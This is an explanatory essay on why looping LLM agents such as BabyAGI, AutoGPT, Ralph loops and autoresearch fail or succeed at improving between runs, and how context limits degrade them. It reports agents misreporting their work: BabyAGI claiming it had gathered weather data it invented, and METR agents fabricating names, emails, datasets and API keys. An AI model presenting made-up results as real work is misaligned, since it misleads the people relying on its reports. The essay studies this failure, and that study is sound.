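# Why looping LLM agents often fail to improve, and how feedback between runs can change that

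## How a task-loop agent works

A task-loop agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model to work towards an objective a person has stated. The model writes a list of tasks, orders it and carries out the task at the top, and then the program repeats the process. Two of the best-known examples, BabyAGI and AutoGPT, appeared in the spring of 2023. Hopes for them were high. Yohei Nakajima, the venture capitalist who wrote BabyAGI, told Fortune (2023) that it started from the idea of a fully autonomous company run by GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

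An agent can repeat such a loop many times without getting better at the work. Much of the reason is the text the model receives at each step, because these loops pass on nothing else.

### The model and the program around it

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In the agents described here, the weights are frozen, so using the model doesn't change them. A model that has just failed at a task is the same model on the next call. It can respond differently only because it receives different text or by chance, since programs often let models pick their words partly at random.

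That text is the prompt. It can contain instructions, an objective, file contents and a record of earlier steps, but all of it must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

A model cannot open a file or visit a website by itself, so it writes a request, called a tool call, in a format the surrounding program recognises. The program carries out the request and adds the outcome to the next prompt. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, describe four agents they built this way at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. At each step the model could write some reasoning before choosing an action, such as a command to the operating system. A "scaffolding program" ran the command and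 added the action and its outcome to the prompt, so the model began the next step with a history of the work so far. Scaffolding, also called a harness, is the code, prompts, tools and files that turn a model into an agent.

A cycle is one pass through the loop (choose a task, do it, record the result, update the list). A run is everything from launching the loop to stopping it. A session is a stretch of work within one context window. A long run may contain many sessions, and each starts with only what the harness passes on from earlier ones. In METR's simplest agent, the harness dropped the earliest actions from the prompt once the window was full. The prompt suggested compensating for this by leaving plans and instructions for later sessions in files on the server.

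### The BabyAGI loop

Nakajima shared the first version on Twitter on 28 March 2023, as a "Task-Driven Autonomous Agent", and a few days later published a pared-down script as *babyagi* on the code-sharing site GitHub. The script had 140 lines, of which 105 were working code. It repeats these steps:

1. Take the first task off the list. At the start of a run the list holds a single task, such as "Develop a task list".
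2. Look up earlier work in a database, then send the model a prompt with the objective and the current task.
3. Store the model's answer in the database.
4. Send the answer back to the model in a second prompt, which requests new tasks, and add those to the list.
5. Send the list to the model in a third prompt, which requests a new order, and return to step 1.

The execution agent, task creation agent and prioritization agent in the code are each only a template with blanks that the script fills in. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, which documents a version of the script for the LangChain programming framework, gives the text of all three templates.

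| Template | What the script fills in | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The objective, the current task, the names of up to five earlier tasks | The results of those earlier tasks |
| Task creation | The objective, the latest result, the task that produced it, the names of waiting tasks | Older results, and the names of tasks finished in earlier cycles |
| Prioritisation | The objective, the names of waiting tasks, the number at which the new list should start | All results |

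Nakajima's README describes the database as a way to retrieve task results for context, but the lookup returns only the names of earlier tasks, so the execution prompt lacks their results. hskimim (2023), a Korean blogger, noticed the same thing in BabyAGI's own code that May in *babyagi 에 대해 알아보자*. The earliest version may have left out even the names. The README lists only a general description, the objective and the task as the contents of the execution prompt, and waynejo's *babyagi_scala*, a Scala translation of the script, fetches the earlier tasks but never puts them into the prompt.

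LangChain's code also runs the same lookup for every task, because it searches for stored results that resemble the objective rather than the current task. An agent with fifty finished tasks would retrieve the names of the five whose results are closest to the objective, even if the current task depends on a different one.

The other two templates affect how the list grows. The task-creation prompt forbids new tasks that overlap with waiting ones but doesn't list finished tasks, so the model may well propose work that the agent did ten cycles earlier. The prioritisation prompt includes the instruction "Do not remove any tasks", so unless the model makes a mistake, a task leaves the list only when the agent carries it out. Nakajima's announcement, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, which GPT-4 wrote from the code, warned that the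 agent might create tasks faster than it completed them. hskimim was more hopeful and expected that the rule against overlap would stop the agent from adding new tasks, but only after many cycles.

### Three cycles of a weather report

LangChain's guide includes the record of a run limited to three cycles. The objective was to write that day's weather report for San Francisco, but the model had no tools, so it could not find out the weather.

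In the first cycle, the only task was to make a to-do list. The model wrote one with four items, and the task-creation and prioritisation prompts turned it into a list of five tasks, with writing the report third.

The second cycle's task was to gather data on the day's temperature range. The model replied that it had gathered the data and that temperatures would run from 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, but it had made the figures up. The script still stored them as a result, and the model used them to propose five more tasks, including a comparison with historical averages. The list now had nine entries, and writing the report had dropped to eighth.

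In the third cycle, the task was to check current conditions. The model reported 65 degrees and clear skies. It also gave the day's range as 60 to 70 degrees, which contradicted its answer from the previous cycle. The templates could explain the contradiction, because the third execution prompt included the name of the earlier temperature-range task but not the numbers from its answer. The run then hit its limit and stopped without a report.

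No step in this loop compares a result with the objective. The task-creation prompt contains both, but its instruction is to create more tasks, not to judge whether the last one succeeded. No step changes the prompt templates either, so they are the same in every cycle. The stopping rule doesn't depend on the quality of the work. According to LangChain's *BabyAGI* page, the loop ends when the task list is empty or the agent reaches its maximum number of cycles. Nakajima's announcement mentions interim milestones, which would help the system monitor its progress, as a future improvement.

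The same LangChain page attributes the lack of concrete results to the lack of tools. That is fair for the temperatures, since the model could have reported real ones if it had a weather service to call. But a tool would not have helped the agent detect that it was drifting away from the report, and the list would probably have grown in much the same way.

### What AutoGPT added

The developer Toran Richards released AutoGPT within days of BabyAGI. The project's own description, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, presents it as a program that chains together a model's "thoughts" to pursue whatever goal the user sets. It let the model do far more than BabyAGI did. SEP's *How Autonomous AI Agents Leverage Text Completion Capabilities*, a software company's comparison of the two agents, lists reading and writing files, searching Google, browsing websites and running code among AutoGPT's additions.

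The prompt listed these abilities as numbered commands. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), a copy from 19 April, includes commands for running Python files and for shutting down when the task is complete, and the copy in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* has one for sending a tweet. At each step the model had to reply in a fixed format with its reasoning, a plan in short bullet points, criticism of itself and one command. BabyAGI's script kept a task list and sent it out for sorting, but AutoGPT had the model write a new plan in every reply. It was also up to the model to determine when the work was done and issue the shutdown command.

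AutoGPT's prompt told the model to criticise its "big-picture behavior constantly" and to reflect on past decisions to refine its approach. But the model was judging its own work, and self-assessment is generally a weak check. The criticism could also affect only the model's next replies, and did not change the standing instructions the developers had written.

### What went wrong in 2023

METR's evaluation is the most careful account of how agents of this generation behaved. Kinniment and colleagues built agents meant to be about as capable as public ones such as BabyAGI and AutoGPT, which they did not test. They made four agents by combining two versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 with three harnesses, and gave each agent the same 12 tasks. The easiest task was finding a password in a file system, and one of the hardest was retraining a small language model to handle longer texts.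 Nine of the 48 runs succeeded, and no agent completed any of the eight hardest tasks.

Many runs ended in repetition. More than half of one agent's uncompleted tasks ended in a loop where it tried no new way to fix the problem. One agent kept rerunning a failing Python script. The same agent, during a simulated phishing attack of more than a hundred actions, ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong element on a web-hosting company's page.

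Agents also lost information they needed. One created a Bitcoin wallet and then got stuck trying to work out how to access its credentials. Some of METR's agents could delegate work to subagents, which started with an empty context. The messages between them often left out account details that the recipient couldn't get any other way.

In other runs, the model invented what it could not find. One agent, asked for recent hires at a company, made up names and email addresses. Another only had to count the dogs in a picture, but it decided to train an image-recognition model and made up a dataset and OpenAI API keys. Agents also misread their errors, for example by concluding that their credentials were invalid when the bug was in their own code.

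BabyAGI's model could not see its earlier results, so it is unsurprising that it contradicted them. METR's harness put each action and its outcome into the prompt, but agents still repeated commands that had just failed, so having a record of the failure in the prompt was not enough to make the model try something else. This evidence comes from one run per agent and task, with the models' randomness set to zero, and Kinniment and colleagues caution that the loops might be sensitive to small changes in that setting or in the harness.

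### Finishing, improving and the two loops

These findings are about the models of 2023. The models of 2026 complete far longer tasks, which makes it easier to see that finishing a task is different from improving between runs. An agent that clicked the wrong element of a web page over and over until its run ended did neither. A current agent may well finish a task, then make the same detours on the next similar one. An agent can also fail at a hard task every time while getting closer with each run. Whether an agent can do the work and whether it gets better at it therefore need separate tests, and the second test needs a definition of "better".

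The cycles described so far form an inner loop, which works towards a fixed objective. An outer loop examines finished runs and changes the instructions, the tools, the stored notes or the objective itself before the next run starts.

People acted as a kind of outer loop for BabyAGI by editing its prompts and code. The early task-creation template specified that new tasks be returned "as an array", although the script split the reply at line breaks. By the time hskimim copied the code in May 2023, the template specified one task per line, and the prioritisation template had gained an explanation of what makes a task important. A later version, shown in the Chinese code walkthrough *BabyAGI源码解读(2)*, lets the model answer that there are no tasks to add, and keeps the old list if the prioritisation call returns nothing. Programmers presumably made these edits after seeing runs go wrong. Each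 edit applied to every later run, and the inner loop could not have made any of them. To do this job, a program would have to read the record of a run, work out which instruction had caused the trouble, rewrite it, and check that the next run went better as a result.

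## Repeating, accumulating and improving

An agent's results often rise with the number of cycles. This may be because the agent has had more attempts at the same task, finished more parts of one large job, or become better at tasks it hasn't met before. Only the last is improvement, but the other two can make results rise just as steeply.

### More attempts at the same task

Suppose an agent has a fixed chance p of completing a task on each attempt, and no attempt affects another. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success within k attempts is

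1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1, the chance of at least one success is 10% after one attempt, 41% after five, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty. The agent learns nothing between attempts, so if the first nineteen fail, its chance on the twentieth is still 10%.

Extra attempts help only if they differ and something recognises a success. METR's 2023 agents sometimes reran the same failing command, which used more cycles with little chance of a different result. An average success rate can also make extra attempts look more useful than they are. An agent that always completes the same one of ten tasks and never completes the other nine has an average of 10%, but it still completes only that one task when given twenty attempts at each.

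Repetition is useful where a reliable test exists. *BenchmarkAnything* (2026) describes a system that turns existing software into programs for testing processor designs in simulation. An agent keeps trying to build each piece of software until the result passes fixed checks, such as running without crashing. The agent uses each failure to decide what to repair next, so its chances of passing can rise with each attempt. But the repairs apply to one build, so unless the agent carries something over, it starts the next build no better prepared than it started the first.

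### The Ralph loop

Retrying is enough when one good result completes the task. Creating a new programming language requires thousands of results that fit together, so each session has to build on earlier ones. In July 2025 the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley published a loop for jobs like this and named it Ralph, after Ralph Wiggum from *The Simpsons*. *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* presents its purest form as a single line of shell script that repeatedly gives a coding agent the same prompt file.

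Every pass starts with an empty context window, a choice that has to do with how models handle long contexts. The agent finds out where the project stands from files. With Huntley's prompts, a pass goes roughly like this:

1. The agent reads the specifications and a to-do list called fix_plan.md, which is in order of priority.
2. It picks the most important item and searches the code to check that the feature doesn't already exist.
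3. It writes the code and runs the tests for that part.
4. If the tests pass, it updates the list and saves the changes in Git, a program that keeps a project's version history.
5. The session ends, and the script starts another with the same prompt.

BabyAGI's execution prompt contained at most the names of earlier tasks, but an agent in a Ralph loop can open the code that earlier sessions wrote and build on it. Huntley used the loop to build a programming language called CURSED. According to *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026), the language went through versions in C, Rust and Zig, and Huntley launched it that September.

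According to the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026), the code should converge on the specification over many passes, though this uses a significant number of tokens. The code does not always converge. Huntley warns users that they will sometimes wake up to code that no longer compiles. The agent also sometimes failed to find an existing feature and wrote it again, or left a placeholder where a feature should be. The loop wasted a lot of time because the specification defined one keyword in two conflicting ways, which Huntley took a month to notice. Dex had one agent write specifications from half a page of notes and another build the software from them, but read neither result closely. The software was poor, and the specifications were far from what Dex wanted. The team was happier with a six-hour loop that tidied up existing code, following standards that Dex and a colleague had spent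 an hour writing.

Huntley did much of the learning in this process by watching the agent's output for bad habits and adding an instruction to the prompt for each one, such as the order to search before writing. *everything is a ralph loop*, Huntley's post of January 2026, advises others to watch the loop too and to fix each kind of failure so that it never happens again. As with BabyAGI, a person served as the outer loop. The agent could do a little of the learning itself, because the prompt included an instruction to record the right command for compiling or running the project, once the agent had worked it out, in a file called AGENT.md for later sessions.

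### Autoresearch and the keep-or-undo rule

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a loop with a much narrower aim, in which an agent looks for better ways to train a small language model (Karpathy, 2026). The agent may edit only the training script. A second file, which it must not change, prepares the data and calculates the score, and a person writes the instructions in a third. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it wasn't trained on, so lower is better. The agent changes the script, trains the model for five minutes, checks the score, keeps or discards the change and starts again. That allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

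Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, adapts autoresearch to economic forecasting and writes out its keep-or-undo rule as an algorithm. If s_k is the score of experiment k and b_k is the best score so far, then

b_k = min(b_(k−1), s_k)

When the new score is lower, the agent keeps the change and the new score becomes the best. Otherwise, it restores the previous script and the best score stays the same. Either way, b_k is no higher than b_(k−1), so the best score never gets worse, whatever makes the changes. Even a program that edited the script at random would produce a curve that never rises, and if the evaluator is noisy, a lucky measurement can become the best score. The shape of the curve is therefore not evidence that the agent is learning.

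Under the instructions, the agent also has to judge whether a gain justifies the complexity it adds. Verdent, a company that makes coding tools, explains in its guide to autoresearch that a tiny gain isn't worth keeping if it adds ugly complexity, while deleting code without losing performance always counts as an improvement.

An agent can undo a change and still keep a record of it. In Shin's version, the agent logs every experiment as a keep, a discard or a crash before it decides whether to restore the old script. It can then read about a failed edit when it chooses what to try next, even after removing that edit from the script. Over three runs and 661 experiments, Shin's agents kept 149 changes, discarded 504 and crashed 8 times.

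Karpathy's best-known result comes from a run of about two days. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports 700 experiments and 20 useful changes, which together made a larger model 11% faster to train. According to the blog post *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent worked on a 12-layer model, and applying its changes to a 24-layer model cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or by 10.9%. At the repository's setting of five minutes per experiment, 700 experiments in a row would take 58 hours, which is longer than two days, so either the reported figures are rounded, some runs ended early, or this run used a different set-up.

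Some critics told Karpathy that autoresearch had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods for tuning models automatically. According to Kahn, Karpathy replied that an early form of AutoML was "totally useless by comparison", because autoresearch uses a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from previous experiments.

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They gave nine methods the same task, with 24 hours of training time and three runs each. All started from Karpathy's script, which scored about 0.991. The classical methods could change only 14 settings, such as the learning rate, while the code-editing agent could rewrite the script.

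| Method | Mean best score (lower is better) | Experiments that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Centaur, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |

CMA-ES and TPE are classical methods that use the scores so far to estimate where good settings lie. Centaur is a hybrid that gives CMA-ES's estimates to a language model, which makes about 30% of the proposals.

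Random search beat the starting script without using earlier results, so that gain came from repetition alone. The agent with Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time, did far better than random search, but much of its lead may have come from what the model had learned about training language models before the run, rather than from anything it learned during the run. TPE started without that background and did about as well using only the record of its own trials; the gap between the two was about a tenth of the variation between runs. The smaller language models made poor use of the record of their trials. Two other methods, both using the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, had access to every earlier result and still ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of experiments, about as often as random search. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that these two methods had failed to learn which settings cause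 memory failures.

### A definition of improvement

To separate learning from everything else that pushes a curve up, it helps to be exact about what can change. Call the carried state S. It contains whatever survives into the next session or run, such as files, notes, tools and memory entries. If the weights, the prompt and the rest of the harness stay fixed, the agent's behaviour on a task depends only on the task, on S and on chance. Now take a set of held-out tasks, meaning tasks the agent has not learned from, and define

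V(S) = the agent's expected score on a held-out task when it starts with state S

The expected score is an average over the tasks and over the model's random choices, so one lucky run doesn't count. The agent has improved between an earlier state S₀ and a later state S₁ if

V(S₁) > V(S₀)

Both states need the same number of attempts and the same amount of time, or the comparison will also measure the effect of repetition. If an outer loop rewrites the prompt between runs, the prompt becomes part of S. V can also fall, for instance when a note misleads the agent. The result also depends on which held-out tasks are used, because an agent can improve at one kind of work and not at another.

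*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes an experiment in which S is easy to identify. Claude Opus 5 works on a program in repeated sessions. Before each session, the harness resets the files to the last version the agent saved in Git and loads the same instructions. The agent can write code, tools and notes. It remembers nothing from earlier sessions, so only what it saved can affect the next one. If a late session goes about the work better than an early one, either the saved files or luck must explain the difference.

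The definition applies to the agent, but a test of what the agent makes can easily be mistaken for a test of the agent itself. Shin's agents searched for a better way to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. On the data they searched, the three methods they found had errors 14%, 49% and 19% lower than a simple average of the forecasts. Shin then tried the methods on data from 2017 to 2025, which he had added only after the search. Two still had lower errors than the simple average, by about 6% and 19%, while the third had errors 9% higher. With only 36 quarters of data, none of these differences is statistically clear. Even a clear result would have shown only that the forecasting methods also work on new data. To test whether the agent had improved, Shin would have needed to give it new forecasting problems, once with its log and once without.

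Suppose an agent builds an app over fifty sessions. Each session adds a working feature, so the graph of finished features climbs steadily. If the held-out tasks are to build other apps, the code is probably of little use, and the agent is about as good after session fifty as after session one. If the tasks are to add more features to the same app, the agent may well have improved, because it has components to reuse and perhaps a file like AGENT.md that records the build command. It could also have become worse at adding features, if the code is now so tangled that every change breaks something.

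In autoresearch, S contains the training script and the log. The script gets better, and in Karpathy's run the changes also helped a larger model, so they were useful beyond the small model they were found on. But as Kahn points out, the agent was tuning a much smaller model, not itself. The speed-up also doesn't show that the agent became better at research. Showing that would require a comparison on a new training problem, in which an agent with the log of 700 experiments found good changes sooner than one without it. The log might well help if the new problem were similar. The run's own curve isn't enough to tell, because easy gains tend to come first, and an agent that was becoming more skilful could still find fewer improvements each day.

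The clearest case is an agent that saves a tool and later uses it on new problems. Suppose an agent has to extract figures from scanned invoices and gets 40% of them right. During one run it writes a program that straightens the scans, and saves the program with a note on when to use it. On a fresh set of invoices it gets 70% right with the tool and 40% without it. V has gone up, although the weights and the prompt haven't changed. If all the new invoices were already straight, the tool would make no difference, and a bug in it could make the agent worse.

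### Where loops work, and the code they leave behind

By June 2026 some well-known programmers were urging others to let loops do their prompting. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) collects their arguments. Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, said in an interview that loops now prompt Claude and "my job is to write loops". Addy Osmani, who named the practice loop engineering, defined it as replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent. The appeal is that work continues without anyone watching, provided something other than the agent that did the work checks the result. By Osmani's account, Mozilla used a loop to produce 423 security fixes for Firefox in a month, and an engineer at the payments company Stripe put its agents' output at about 1,300 proposed code changes a week. Lulla and colleagues know of no published study or dataset that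 supports these numbers. Even if the numbers are right, they measure only how much work was finished, and an agent could finish that much every week without improving.

The programmer Armin Ronacher is more divided. *The Coming Loop*, Ronacher's essay of June 2026, says that loops already work "astonishingly well" for some jobs. Ronacher has used one to translate a software library into another programming language. Loops also suit security scanning, research and the search for faster code, where an agent can try something, measure it and throw away the failures. Ronacher thinks many of these jobs either transform existing code or produce code that nobody means to keep for long, and that this matters more than whether a program can measure the goal.

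Code that has to last is different. Ronacher finds that models respond to a local failure with a local defence. Suppose a program sometimes saves a record without a date, and another part of the program crashes when it reads that record. A good programmer would make it impossible to save a record without a date. A model tends to add a check where the crash happened, and a later session adds another check when the same problem appears elsewhere. The program looks sturdier with every pass but becomes harder to understand. A keep-or-undo rule based only on tests wouldn't stop this, because the program still passes the tests after each check is added. In terms of the definition, the agent has finished more work while V, for future changes to the same program, may be falling. Ronacher is reporting experience and taste, not measurements. Ronacher still expects loops to spread, because competitors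 and attackers will use them.

Huntley and Dex took opposite sides in a debate at a 2026 conference, but their positions were closer than that suggests. According to AI Engineer's summary, Huntley's side defended loops backed by discipline, infrastructure and tests. Dex's side accepted unattended loops for mechanical work with a clear specification and good tests, but doubted that a loop could determine whether it had built the right thing.

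Most of the loops researchers can find in public do something more modest. Lulla and colleagues searched 36,487 software projects on GitHub and confirmed autonomous loops in 217, or 0.6%. In 180 of these, the loops started in response to events in the project, mostly to review proposed code changes. The search would have missed loops that run on a programmer's own computer. It found none of the state files that advocates of loop engineering recommend, but a closer inspection of 256 projects, with Claude Code doing the first round of labelling, recorded some form of carried state in 35. A review loop that carries nothing over between runs can catch many bugs, but it won't get better at finding them.

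## What context limits do to a long-running loop

A Ralph loop empties the context window after every pass, but many agents let their history build up, so each command and its result stay in the prompt for the next step. Eventually the history no longer fits, and the harness has to drop or summarise part of it. The agent may then repeat work or break a rule that is no longer in its prompt. The model may also start to use its prompt less effectively well before the window is full.

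### When the history no longer fits

If an agent has a 200,000-token context window and each cycle adds 6,000 tokens, the window has room for 33 cycles, or 198,000 tokens, not counting the instructions. If the harness then replaces that history with a summary a tenth as long, 19,800 tokens remain, an average of 600 per cycle.

The summary takes up room too, so the window fills again after 30 more cycles. The second summary has to cover those cycles and the first summary. If it shortens everything equally, the first 33 cycles are down to 60 tokens each. After a third summary, at cycle 93, they have 6 tokens each, or four or five words. A larger window only delays this. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists a window of 1.05 million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, enough for 175 of these cycles.

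A model can summarize better by keeping the important parts in full than by shortening everything equally, but it has to choose those parts before it knows what later cycles will need. Suppose an agent that maintains a web shop upgrades the payment software in cycle 12, finds that the upgrade breaks the checkout, and undoes it. If the summary leaves this out, the agent may well try the same upgrade in cycle 50. Or suppose the owner adds a rule in cycle 20 that the agent must not alter the customer database. A harness can resend the original objective after each summary, which preserves any rules in it, but a rule added during the run is kept only if the summary includes it.

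*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) gives an example from BrowseComp, a set of questions that take long web searches to answer. The harness summarised the history at fixed intervals, and one summary, made in the middle of a line of reasoning, left out four facts that the agent had verified. The agent then had to guess.

On some tasks, even the best fixed-length summary must eventually fail. Belcak and colleagues describe an agent that keeps tossing a coin and may later need the outcome of any toss. Because the outcomes are random, a fixed-length summary can't hold them all as the list grows. The agent could still look up any outcome if the harness kept a complete log outside the context window and gave the agent access to it.

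### When everything still fits

*Context Rot* (2025), a report by the database company Chroma, tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Longer inputs usually contain more distracting text, so either the length or the distracting text could be the cause.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of input length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems in maths, programming and general knowledge and inserted unrelated essays between the information and the question. Separately, they asked the models to recite each problem word for word, to check that the models could still find it. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than with short inputs.

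Accuracy often fell even when the padding was only blank space, but the size of the drop varied widely. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 1 percentage point on general knowledge and Claude 3.5 lost 67.6, while Gemini gained 6.2 points on school maths. Du and colleagues also stopped the model from attending to the padding but kept the gap it occupied. Accuracy still fell, and they concluded that length alone lowers accuracy.

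Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this for fact retrieval. Each test text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to supply the code. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time. When Liu filled the same space with sentences of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Hiding neutral filler of this length, as Du and colleagues had done, lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy at all. The drop with hidden filler may therefore come from the unnatural gap rather than the length.

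Liu explains the effect of rival sentences through attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens when it produces the next one. If the answer has a score of s* and the other tokens have scores s_j, the answer's share of the attention is

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j))

If the answer scores 8 and a thousand neutral tokens score 0 each, the answer gets 2,981 / 3,981 of the attention, or 75%. If one other token that also scores 8 replaces all the neutral tokens, the answer gets 50%. In Liu's trials with five small models, the answer's share of attention predicted errors far better than length did.

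But nothing in Liu's texts marked which of the river's codes was correct, so even a careful human reader would have had to guess. Sentences about other things, such as the code of a mountain, did little harm in the shorter texts where Liu could test them separately. The main danger for a loop would then be contradictory records. An agent's history may contain "the tests fail" from cycle 8 and "the tests pass" from cycle 15, and a harness can help by deleting or dating the older entry. Length could still harm reasoning, which is what Du and colleagues mostly tested. Blank space also hurt Liu's model on general-knowledge questions.

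*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) used a test that looks more like an agent's loop. Qwen3-8B received 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write a running count, do a small calculation and report whether it had seen the same code before. The whole history always fitted in the window. The model never got the count wrong in 20 runs on each of two machines. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in every run, although the calculations showed no clear change. The count also went wrong in all 20 runs that included a list of the codes seen so far, which ought to have been useful.

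Even without inserted text, the model got worse at recognising repeats. In the second half of the runs on one machine, it missed 20 of 80 codes that had first appeared 150 records earlier. It also reported 39 of 3,740 new codes as repeats, up from 1 of 3,860 in the first half. An agent with the same weakness would redo some finished tasks and skip others it had never done. However, Qwen3-8B is a small model, and Serval ran it with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

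### Mistakes that stay in the record

Long tasks would be hard even if a model never became less accurate at individual steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and one error ruins the task, the chance of getting t steps right is p^t. With p = 0.99, that drops below one half after 69 steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether p falls during a task and whether the model's own errors contribute to the decline.

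Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary in which every word stood for a number. At each turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number, even if the total it started from was wrong. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy dropped with an error-free history, the cause would be length, and any further drop when the history contained errors would be due to those errors.

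Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell both as the history grew longer and as it contained more errors. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100, so greater size largely removed the effect of length. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because much of a model's training consists of predicting the likeliest next words, and after a string of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

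Models that reason at length before answering may be protected from the effects of their earlier errors. The Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did equally well at turn 100 no matter what share of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. They didn't refer back to those answers in their reasoning. Telling models to check their previous answers was less effective: it helped some at first, but the checks used up the context window and contained mistakes of their own.

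Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found the problem in newer models too. They put wrong answers to a question into the history as if the model had given them, then asked the question again. For GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, five wrong answers lowered accuracy in programming by 36% on average. Wrong answers lowered it by 37% in spatial maths problems. Gemini did worse even though it could use up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning, so reasoning isn't always enough to prevent the problem. Unlike the running total, which has a new right answer each turn, this test repeated the same question. That difference may matter, because the model could copy an earlier answer.

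Even correct answers in the context made the models' later answers less varied. For each of five programming problems, Nam and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a history containing the same working solution as five earlier replies. On three of the problems, it then gave a single solution in all 50 attempts, where it had previously produced 13, 3 and 27 different ones. A history full of one approach can therefore make retries less useful. But the models in this study had no sign that their earlier answers were wrong. An agent that runs tests gets error messages, which may help it try a different approach, although METR's 2023 agents often repeated a command after seeing it fail.

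*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar problems in realistic work by giving four large open models difficult search questions and windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. Long before the window was full, the models often gave up or gave a wrong answer that they described as uncertain. GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its BrowseComp searches in one of these ways. Prompting it up to twice to keep searching lowered the figure only to 57.8%.

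Among GLM-4.7's searches of similar length, those with more failed steps generally ended this way more often. This fits the idea that a record of failure makes the model less likely to keep searching, but harder questions would also lead to both more failed steps and more giving up. Removing failures from the history is a better test, and Xia and colleagues ran that too.

### Summaries, fresh starts and lookups

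Compaction replaces older history with a summary, which the harness asks the model to write when the history reaches a set length. The agent continues with a record of its progress, but loses exact wording, numbers and anything else the summary leaves out. The summary can also preserve the agent's mistakes. If the web-shop agent wrongly decided that a password was invalid, the summary may state this as fact and omit the error message that would have shown otherwise.

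A context reset clears the conversation more completely than compaction does. The agent writes a handoff file with the state of the work and the next steps, and the harness closes the session. A new session starts with an empty window, reads the file and inspects the project. This removes the failed attempts from the context, but it also loses everything missing from the file or the project, and each new session uses time and tokens to work out where the work stands. In practice, resets and compaction overlap, because some harnesses that compact also start a new conversation with the summary in it.

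The third remedy is to store results outside the window and retrieve them by similarity, as BabyAGI's database did. The harness turns each result into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each new task, it converts a query the same way, finds the stored results with the closest numbers and adds a few to the prompt. The originals survive, but the agent gets them without the events around them, and the search may miss an important result that uses different words. A search for "checkout error" might miss the note about the payment upgrade, and might well return three contradictory reports on the checkout from different days, the kind of text that caused the most trouble in Liu's experiment.

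Xia and colleagues compared several ways of shortening the history with keeping all of it. These are their results on a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions:

| Method | Qwen3.5-397B: accuracy | Qwen3.5-397B: tool calls | GLM-4.7: accuracy | GLM-4.7: tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the full history | 35.0% | 21.7 | 33.8% | 27.7 |
| Summarise at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 57.7 | 49.0% | 62.8 |
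| Delete old tool results at 32,000 tokens | 44.6% | 40.8 | 46.0% | 46.3 |
| Delegate parts of the search to subagents | 54.0% | 57.4 | 44.0% | 65.8 |

Every method raised accuracy, but the agents also made far more tool calls. With summaries, the rate at which Qwen3.5 gave up or guessed fell from 53.4% to 2.4%. Instead, 38% of its searches ended without an answer, mostly because it reached the 100-turn limit. Much of the gain therefore came from searching for longer. On one easier set of questions, running the full-history agent several times and voting on the answer matched or beat the best of these methods.

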